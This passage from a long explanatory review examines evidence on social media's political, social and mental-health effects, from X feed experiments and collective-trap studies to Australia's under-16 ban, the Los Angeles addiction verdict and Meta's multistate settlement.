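The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier's team acknowledge that the sample is too small to be sure of this.

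People's party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not change detectably in either direction. Someone can decide that immigration matters more than she had thought without changing her party or coming to dislike the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

### Following an account and keeping it

X's algorithm increased the share of conservative posts in participants' feeds from 15% to 17%, of liberal posts from 32% to 33%, and of posts by political activists from 22% to 27%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones with and without the algorithm, probably in part because the participants included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

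Some users then followed the accounts they had discovered. Gauthier's team collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The difference was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm on did not significantly change how many people followed liberal accounts or news outlets, and switching it off did not significantly change whom people followed.

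Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years may have followed dozens of accounts that it suggested. Posts from those accounts will still appear after the person switches to the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by recording what participants would see in a chronological feed at the end of the study. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of the posts in this recorded feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had been switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks than for those who had not. The result comes from the few hundred participants who ran the browser extension, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. The difference is also surprisingly large, since the share of people who followed any conservative account was only 3.7 points higher in the group that switched. People who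 already followed some conservative accounts may have added more, or the small sample may exaggerate the change.

### Did the opinions persist?

Gauthier's team did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The people whose opinions shifted were still using the algorithmic feed when they answered the final survey. The evidence that its effects persist comes from other people, who had used the algorithmic feed before the study and whose opinions did not change after it was turned off. Seven weeks of data cannot show that an effect is permanent, though PsyPost describes the idea behind the study as a "permanent mark on user behavior".

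Inferring one group's response from the other's assumes that both respond to the algorithm in the same way. Users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who do may differ from those who keep the default. If the algorithm had never influenced the default users, switching it off would have had no effect to undo, and the results would be the same.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility by giving some participants more weight in the analysis, so that the two groups matched in age, education and other recorded traits. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it.

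They also acknowledge that the results apply to one platform in one period. X's algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative content, and an algorithm with another owner, or one that promoted both sides equally, might have different effects. X could also have changed its ranking during the study without telling anyone. All the participants used X at least several times a month, and people who rarely open it would probably be less affected.

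### Pushing hostile posts down the feed

Another experiment on X did change affective polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign and reordered their algorithmic feeds (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

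Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server when they opened it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. For the first three days, the extension left every feed unaltered. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to the feeds of others. Each treatment had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

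The next day, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from 0.2 to 4.8, so either effect could be close to zero. But the results of the two experiments are consistent, and ratings participants gave in the feed during the week showed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues say the effects are about as large as three years of the national trend in hostility between the parties.

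In a quarter of the answers to the final survey, participants thought the extension had affected their experience, but many of them guessed at changes the researchers had not made. They were therefore probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants' anger and sadness also rose or fell while they were using the altered feeds, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi's team did not question participants again, so nobody knows whether the change in their feelings towards the other party lasted longer than a day.

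These findings need not contradict the Meta studies, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) says they do. The treatments were very different. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what Piccardi's participants saw at the start, and the extension removed nine-tenths of them from view, or roughly ten posts in every hundred. When Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content on Facebook, the share of posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, or about one post in 300. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap between these reductions is large enough to explain why only one team found an effect.

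Adding hostile posts may have more influence than removing them. In the experiment that added them, exposure rose by 23%, or two or three more posts in every hundred, yet people's feelings changed about as much as in the experiment that removed ten in every hundred. Nyhan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, explaining that they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it because an increase might harm participants. The estimates on X are too imprecise to confirm that adding posts has the larger effect.

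### Explanations that fit the results

The amount of politics in the feed probably explains some of the difference between the platforms. Nearly half of the posts in both feeds on X were political, far more than on Facebook, so a change in ranking affects more political posts. But this cannot explain why switching on X's algorithm had an effect while switching it off did not.

Persistence could explain this in two ways. People may keep seeing posts that support their new opinions from accounts they follow, or the opinions may last without such posts. In the second case, someone who has come to distrust Zelensky might still distrust him after unfollowing everyone who criticised him.

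If follow lists are responsible, opinions should start to change back when people stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. The results of Piccardi's team are consistent with this, because their extension pushed down hostile posts from followed accounts too, which a chronological feed does not do. Gauthier and colleagues argue that deactivation is also consistent with it, since people who leave a platform stop seeing posts from every account they follow. They point out that deactivation in 2020 reduced self-reported net votes for Trump. But that result missed the threshold the deactivation researchers had set in advance, and the effect on affective polarisation was tiny, so the deactivation evidence only weakly supports the explanation.

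A two-stage experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would move people from X's chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then back for another seven. When they switch people back, they would also restore the original follow lists of a randomly chosen half. A control group would stay on the chronological feed throughout.

If opinions changed back only among people whose lists of followed accounts were restored, those accounts had kept the opinions in place. If opinions stayed changed in both halves, they had lasted without the help of those accounts. If opinions changed back in both halves, the algorithm's effect would not be persistent, and the most likely explanation for the original result would be that people who choose the chronological feed react differently from those who accept the default.

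A platform could measure how the algorithm affects people who accept the default by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join, before they have chosen a setting or followed anyone. Nyhan and colleagues also recommend studying new users and running experiments for longer. Outside researchers would need the platform's help to reach people as they join, and the platform would have to record every change it made to its ranking during the study.

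## Effects of a platform on a whole society

Assigning new users to a feed at random would improve on the existing experiments, but everyone else's feed would stay the same. Politicians, newspapers and friends would have little reason to adapt until everyone's feed changed, like the creators who ignore a small A/B test. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for its more negative posts was responding to its whole audience, so an experiment on a sample of its readers would not have detected this response.

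An experiment on individuals can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose ten friends plan their Saturdays in an Instagram group. If a researcher pays one of them to leave, she misses an invitation and spends the evening alone, which suggests that Instagram improves her social life. If all ten leave, they phone each other and meet as before. The first result correctly describes what happens when one person leaves, but it doesn't show how Instagram has affected the group.

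### Leaving alone and leaving together

A product has a network effect if each person has more reason to use it when more people use it. The usual explanation is that a bigger network is better for its members, as with the telephone, but a bigger network can also give people a reason to join by making life worse for those outside it. A product is a collective trap if many people use it because others do but would prefer that nobody used it.

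In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for a collective trap among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked students to choose between keeping a social media account and closing it for four weeks at a range of prices. Students knew that the researchers might carry out one of their choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

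The questions covered three situations. In the first, only the student answering left the platform. In the second, researchers also offered to pay the other participating students at the same university to leave. In the third, all participating students left together, including the one answering. The researchers said they would carry out the second or third if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. The table shows average answers from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

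| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The fall from the first row to the second measures the ordinary network effect, in which an app is worth less when fewer friends use it. The third row shows that the average user would prefer a campus without TikTok. If such a campus counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need another $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She is trapped on the app because leaving alone would be worse for her than staying.

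Collective traps are a reason not to treat use as proof of benefit, separate from problems of self-control. A student in such a trap may be rational and never scroll longer than she intended, but she would still be better off if the app did not exist. A company can also profit by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which singles out people who text from Android phones by showing their messages in green bubbles.

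Users disagree more than the averages show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for a month. The answers also depend on the question. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 57% of Instagram users say they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, more than would pay for the break. Only 33% of TikTok users say the same of TikTok, far fewer than would pay. A month without an app may appeal to people who would not want to lose it for good.

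Some students may also have answered out of a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. The researchers therefore asked users of map apps the same questions, and on average these users wanted to keep the apps even if everyone would leave together. A more serious problem is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused were less likely to want a world without Instagram (39% against 57%). The study is good evidence that many students are in a trap, but it can't give an average for all students, let alone for older users.

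When people leave a platform together, this also changes what they do instead. In early January 2025, when American TikTok users thought the government might soon ban the app, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 of them how much they would have to be paid to give up another app. They valued Snapchat more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok, but not if they were the only ones to leave. Snapchat is mainly for messages, so it becomes a better substitute when friends need somewhere else to talk.

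The same paper describes a two-week challenge in which more than 800 students at the University of Chicago limited their time on TikTok and Instagram. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. In earlier experiments where individuals left an app, between 9% and 41% of the freed time went to other apps. The challenge had no control group, and two of the researchers have a financial stake in the company that supplied data for the study. Still, the result suggests that when a group cuts back on some apps together, most of that time can go to other social apps.

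### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Economists have used several accidents in how social networks spread as natural experiments. Pavel Durov launched VK, Russia's most popular social network, in October 2006, soon after he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He approved the first accounts himself, and most went to students there. They brought in friends and relatives from home, which gave their home cities an early lead in users that network effects then enlarged. Five years later, VK had more users in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's time.

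*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used this accident to study the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011. On the first weekend after the vote, people protested in 133 of the 625 cities in the study. Cities that send many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for how many students each city sent a few years before and after Durov studied there. The numbers from those other years did not predict VK use or protest.

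"Social Media and Protest Participation" estimates that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, which lends some support to a causal effect. However, the exact sizes of these effects are best treated as uncertain, because a corrigendum the journal published online in 2023 cites work on weak instruments, which are sources of chance variation that predict the thing under study too loosely for precise estimates.

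The evidence suggests that VK increased protest by helping people who were already angry to organise, rather than by turning people against the government. In cities with more VK users, support for the government was higher, and people were less likely to say weeks before the election that they were ready to protest. The effect on protest was larger in bigger cities and appeared only above a certain level of VK use. Among larger cities, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, even though news of the fraud circulated on both.

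An experiment on individual feeds would have found almost none of this. A man who joins VK when nobody else in his city uses it can't learn about marches from others there or invite them to one. Once VK spreads, he has far more opportunity to act on his opinions, even if the opinions themselves stay the same.

### Twitter, Facebook and American elections

Chance also partly determined where Twitter spread. It grew slowly until March 2007, when it advertised at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas. According to a column on VoxEU, the campaign quadrupled Twitter's growth rate and gave it a head start in the counties where festival-goers lived.

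In *The effect of social media on elections* (2024), Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared counties where Twitter had a larger or smaller head start. By their estimates, Twitter cost the Republican candidate votes in the presidential races of 2016 and 2020, but it hardly affected races for Congress or presidential races before 2016. In a 2020 draft, they estimated that doubling a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's share by about two percentage points. They attribute the effect to Twitter's relatively liberal content, which may have persuaded moderate voters to oppose Trump.

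This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment on X, in which the algorithm moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction. But the platform changed owners between the two studies. The earlier study also measured the effect of Twitter's presence in a county, while the experiment measured the effect of a ranking algorithm on people who already used X. Neither result supports the general claim that social media helps one political side.

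Facebook's 2010 voting message was a rare randomised experiment on a national scale. On the day of that year's congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 others saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues described the results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (*Nature*, 2012).

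The researchers matched about 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, while the reminder alone had no detectable effect. Close friends of people who saw the pictures also became slightly more likely to vote. The researchers estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

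If those figures are right, a study of only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of its effect. The second figure is less certain because it adds up an effect of about 0.2 percentage points per friend over millions of friendships, so a small error in the effect per friend would change the total a great deal. Even 340,000 people were only about 0.14% of Americans of voting age.

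### Anti-refugee attacks in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Müller and Schwarz also studied violence. Germany recorded more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in about two years from the start of 2015. They measured anti-refugee feeling online by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. They measured local Facebook use by counting the people in each municipality who were active on that page or on the German Nutella page, which was much less political.

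In weeks with many anti-refugee posts, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities with more Facebook users. Facebook may not have caused this difference. A town with many AfD followers may have more people who hate refugees, and the same news may prompt both the posts and the attacks.

To test this, Müller and Schwarz used internet and Facebook outages that were unrelated to refugees. If the news alone drove the attacks, the link between posts and attacks should have continued during an outage. Instead, it essentially vanished in weeks with major Facebook outages, though there were few such weeks, which limits the precision of the result. An early draft's widely reported finding, that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was well above average, is much weaker evidence of cause because it compares different towns.

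The study argues that Facebook quickly spread hostility to refugees among Germans who were prone to it, and that some of them acted on it. It does not claim that Facebook made Germans hostile to refugees. Facebook might have spread the hostility in any of the ways that likes and posts affect language, such as by giving people the false impression that everyone nearby is equally furious.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

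The gravest accusation against a social media company concerns Facebook's role in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. In the years before, cheap phones had brought much of the country online for the first time, largely through Facebook. Nationalist monks, politicians and army officers used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

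In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" there. The mission was more guarded in its report later that year. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response as slow and ineffective. It called for an independent and thorough examination of whether posts had caused violence.

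In November 2018, Facebook published a human rights assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). BSR found that people had used the platform to incite violence offline. According to Facebook's summary, BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent this before 2018, and Facebook agreed. BSR also stressed causes outside Facebook's control, including weak legal institutions and users' inexperience in judging what they read online.

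Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It argued that Facebook not only hosted hateful posts but promoted them by ranking content by engagement, and concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses. Much of its evidence about ranking came from internal documents on how the algorithm behaved in general.

The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook existed. Army operations drove out around 200,000 people in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, and a 1982 law excluded most Rohingya from citizenship. Soldiers acting on orders in 2017 did not need Facebook to prompt them, but years of propaganda may have made other people more willing to join in or ignore the violence.

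There is good evidence that people used Facebook to organise hatred in Myanmar and that the company responded badly to warnings. Nobody knows how many people would have died without Facebook. Researchers have not found chance differences in platform use in Myanmar like those created by Durov's classmates or the German outages, and the army's campaign was too concentrated in one region to compare many towns.

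### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known evidence on mental health comes from Facebook's early expansion. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, reached other colleges in stages and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined its opening dates at 775 colleges with a large health survey of students. They compared how students' answers changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed at colleges that did not yet have it. Later researchers used a similar method to study Tinder.

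An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. The researchers equate this to a rise from 25 to 27 in every hundred students with depression, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and missed more of the social life there. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more.

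Because Facebook quickly reached nearly everyone at a college, the estimate includes its effects on students through their friends and on students who never joined. A study that pays scattered individuals to leave Facebook cannot measure these effects. But the colleges in the comparison received Facebook before it had a News Feed, so ranking software did not cause the harm to students. The result is evidence about social networks rather than recommender systems.

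The statistician Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts the comparison, which assumes that mental health would have changed equally at all the colleges without Facebook. Facebook began with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first colleges to get it already had worse mental health, by about as much as the supposed effect. Without those colleges, the estimate drops to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, so chance could explain it.

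Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, accepts this as a point about the average effect but questions whether Facebook was the cause at all. Both sides agree that 0.059 and 0.085 are close enough to be estimates of the same number. The study therefore makes a small harm plausible but does not establish it.

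### Does leaving make people happier?

The deactivation experiments of 2018 and 2020, which focused mainly on politics, also measured how people felt. In 2018, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In 2020, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

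The participants all left while their friends stayed. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right about the trap, what the participants missed offset part of what they gained by leaving, and leaving together with their friends might have helped them more. But it might have helped less if the whole group had moved to a similar app. The participants also knew they had left, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

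### The dispute over teenagers

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to survey figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. Mental health also worsened among younger teenagers, especially girls. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. He cites the timing, similar trends in several countries, experiments in which people feel better after cutting down on social media, and the larger decline among girls, who use it more.

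Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that the evidence does not support this claim. Most studies of teenagers find only correlations, and teenagers may turn to social media because they are already unhappy. In a report released in December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences also concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

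The correlations are small. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.06 standard deviations below average in well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined social media with television and computers, and that the link is stronger when only girls and social media are considered.

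Researchers also disagree about what experiments on social media and mental health show. Christopher Ferguson averaged the results of 27 experiments in 2024 and found an effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch answered that he had mixed studies lasting a day with studies lasting weeks, and that the longer ones tend to find benefits from reducing social media use. Few of the experiments involved children.

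Haidt also replies that a teenager without an account still grows up among friends who are looking at their phones. If social media harms users and non-users alike, comparing them will show little difference, however large the harm. This point is fair and follows the same logic as the collective trap, but it also protects his theory from most of the evidence that could count against it, because only a change that affects a whole community can test the theory. Braghieri's team studied such a change and roughly estimated, using strong assumptions, that Facebook explains about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

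### Australia's under-16 restriction

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law puts the duty on the companies, so children who get round it commit no offence. In principle it solves the collective trap, since no child has to be the only one to leave.

Most children in Australia have stayed on social media despite the country's restriction. On 31 July 2026 eSafety, Australia's internet regulator, published the first report of a two-year evaluation. The report compares surveys from just before the restriction with surveys from about three months after it. The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after ban* gives the main results for children aged 10 to 15.

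| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Had an account | 52% | 42% |
| Used social media at least daily | 60% | 58% |

Around half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age. According to Given's *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and software had wrongly judged 18% to be old enough. The proportion of parents who did not know that their child used social media rose by 10%. eSafety is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum penalty. The government compares the restriction to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

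Australia's social media ban for under-16s has hardly changed children's lives offline. Eleftheria Online's *Αυστραλία* ("Australia"), a Greek report on the findings, says that the time children spent with friends and family, on sport and on music stayed about the same, and that over 65% of them said the ban had made no difference to their lives. More of them were using messaging and gaming services. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% were on Pinterest and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly.

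These results are useful evidence about enforcement but provide very little evidence about the effects of collective withdrawal. When 81% of children still use the platforms, a child who obeys the law is much like the student who leaves TikTok while her peers stay. Her well-being might fall, but that would not show that children would be worse off if everyone left. VK affected protests only above a certain level of use, and the pressure to stay on a platform may likewise weaken only once use falls well below 81%.

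Even if the companies start to enforce the limit, its effect will be difficult to measure. A comparison of Australian children before and after has to allow for everything else that changes in two years. Sixteen-year-olds, who are allowed to keep their accounts, are an imperfect control group for fifteen-year-olds because the two go to the same schools and have friends in common. If the younger ones leave, the older ones lose part of their network too.

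## Addictive design and who answers for it

Australia's age limit tries to keep children off the platforms but leaves the platforms largely unchanged. American plaintiffs and the European Commission have challenged the design of the products. They argue that companies built apps that are hard to stop using, and that the companies should pay for the damage or change the apps.

### What counts as addictive design

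Addictive design means features that allegedly weaken people's control over how much they use a product. The usual examples are infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay (the next video starts by itself) and push notifications.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl spends four hours a day on a video app, sees many clips about extreme dieting, and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it the same evening. The dieting clips are harmful content. Four hours a day is heavy use, which might be harmless if she were using the app to learn the guitar. Her failed attempts to quit suggest that she has trouble controlling her use, and a doctor might suspect an addiction if her sleep and schoolwork suffered for long enough. Calling the design addictive is a claim about the app, that it makes stopping harder for her by running one clip straight into the next.

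Social media addiction is not an established diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no equivalent for social media. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that a person has lost control over playing, puts it ahead of other parts of life and carries on despite the harm, normally for at least a year. The economists who ran the phone experiment used a looser definition of addiction, so their finding that self-control problems account for 31% of use does not mean that 31% of users are ill.

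Estimates of how many people are affected vary with the definition. In 2019 three Facebook researchers, Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, estimated that about 3% of American users had trouble controlling their use and also reported serious effects on their sleep, work or relationships. In another Facebook survey, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, about one user in eight reported compulsive use that affected sleep, work, parenting or relationships.

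### Why American plaintiffs argue from design

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from legal responsibility for what their users post. If the girl's parents sued over the dieting clips, the company could answer that other people had made them. But the company itself designed infinite scroll and autoplay, so lawyers sue over those features, much as they might sue a carmaker over faulty brakes.

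Platforms reply that the distinction between a feed's design and its content is artificial. They argue that people wouldn't scroll for hours through posts that didn't interest them, so an endless feed does harm only because of the posts in it. Plaintiffs can answer that users would spend less time on the same posts if the feed ended.

The recommender system is the hardest feature to classify because it is part of the product but also chooses which posts people see, much as a newspaper editor chooses what to publish. Companies therefore claim that the constitutional right to free speech protects their ranking. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (November 2025) asked a federal court to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors.

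### The Los Angeles trial

The first of these cases to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified only as K.G.M., or Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted as a child and that this made her mental health problems worse. According to the Associated Press's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026), she also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

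The trial in Los Angeles County Superior Court lasted five weeks. Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the defendants often objected that questions were straying into content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw.

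Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used Meta's internal documents to argue that the company wanted more of people's time and knew that some of them could not control their use. One document listed milestones for Instagram, including a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg testified that these were not targets for staff. Another document described Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little to do with how well teenagers controlled their use, and that those who had been through more hardship were worse at controlling it. The findings helped both sides, because they suggested that Meta knew vulnerable children were at greater risk, but also that a child's troubles might come before the heavy use.

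Meta's lawyers pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". He accepted the second term for a day when Kaley had spent 16 hours on the app. YouTube's lawyers said that YouTube is a video service, more like television than social media, and that Kaley had watched its short-video feed for an average of about a minute a day.

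Kaley had to show that the companies were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care, and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as something that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main or only cause. In a California civil trial, nine of the twelve jurors must find the claim more likely true than not.

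On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and the remaining $1.8 million fell to Google, which owns YouTube. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

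### One plaintiff and the average user

Unless a higher court overturns it, the verdict establishes that two companies were negligent and contributed to one woman's harm. It does not measure how much harm each feature did or the average effect on users.

Proof of a small average effect would not have won the case anyway. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's disputed estimate implies that Facebook's arrival at colleges added two cases of depression to every 25. If so, Facebook caused only two of the resulting 27 cases, or about 7%. A jury that knew nothing else about a depressed student would have to conclude that Facebook had probably not caused her depression. Lawyers therefore need evidence about the individual, such as her medical history and how she used the app.

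A jury can also be right about one person when researchers are right to find hardly any average effect. Imagine that an app makes 5 teenagers in every hundred feel worse by a full standard deviation and makes the other 95 feel better by 0.05. The average change is

(5 × −1 + 95 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = −0.0025 standard deviations,

which no realistic study could tell from zero. One of the five could still have a good case.

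The verdict affects more than Kaley's case, because thousands of similar suits are pending and lawyers on both sides use early verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. Two thousand awards of $6 million would total $12 billion, but other plaintiffs will have different histories, and their juries may decide differently. Some families have brought comparable claims against chatbot companies.

### What the companies' own research showed

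Much of what the public knows about Meta's research comes from leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the *Wall Street Journal* documents including a 2019 slide that said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that for most of the other problems in the survey, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These findings rest on the girls' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

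In 2020, Meta also ran an experiment, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing made public in November 2025, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result. It says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the published deactivation experiments, but it would have been easier to believe if Meta had published the study along with its doubts.

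This research matters in court even when it is weak evidence of harm. A company is negligent only if it could have foreseen a risk, and a warning from its own staff is good evidence that it did. A company may also have misled the public if it described its apps as safe while its researchers were reporting problems. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, US states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages when they sued the company. Companies could conclude that it is safer not to study their users, which would leave outsiders knowing even less.

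### New Mexico and the settlement with 48 states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had accused Meta of endangering children and breaking consumer protection law. Judgments in the case later totaled more than $900 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, and Meta is contesting them.

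A larger case opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states suing Meta claimed that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, hidden the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. Eight days later Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement covers 48 states (all but Florida and New Mexico), the District of Columbia and three territories. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with 29 of the states the same day.

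State officials put the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion. Meta says $12.7 billion of this is certain. That comes to $1.27 billion a year, less than 1% of its advertising revenue in 2024. The rest depends on whether YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt similar restrictions. If they do, Meta would also tighten some of its own limits for users under 18.

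| Default for under-18s | Meta alone | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour on each app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift these limits, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and interrupt teenagers with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor will check compliance, and a new research foundation will receive data from users who consent.

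The hard limits are probably the most effective part of the agreement, because people can ignore a prompt and a teenager who likes her personalised feed has no reason to switch it off. The agreement leaves infinite scroll in place, and the personalised feed remains the default unless a teenager or parent changes it. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp objects that Meta will keep selling young people's attention to advertisers.

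Meta says the restrictions can work only if its rivals adopt them, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an obvious interest in slowing its competitors down, but the evidence partly supports its argument. When students in Chicago cut back on TikTok and Instagram together, they spent most of the saved time on other social apps.

### The European Commission's preliminary findings

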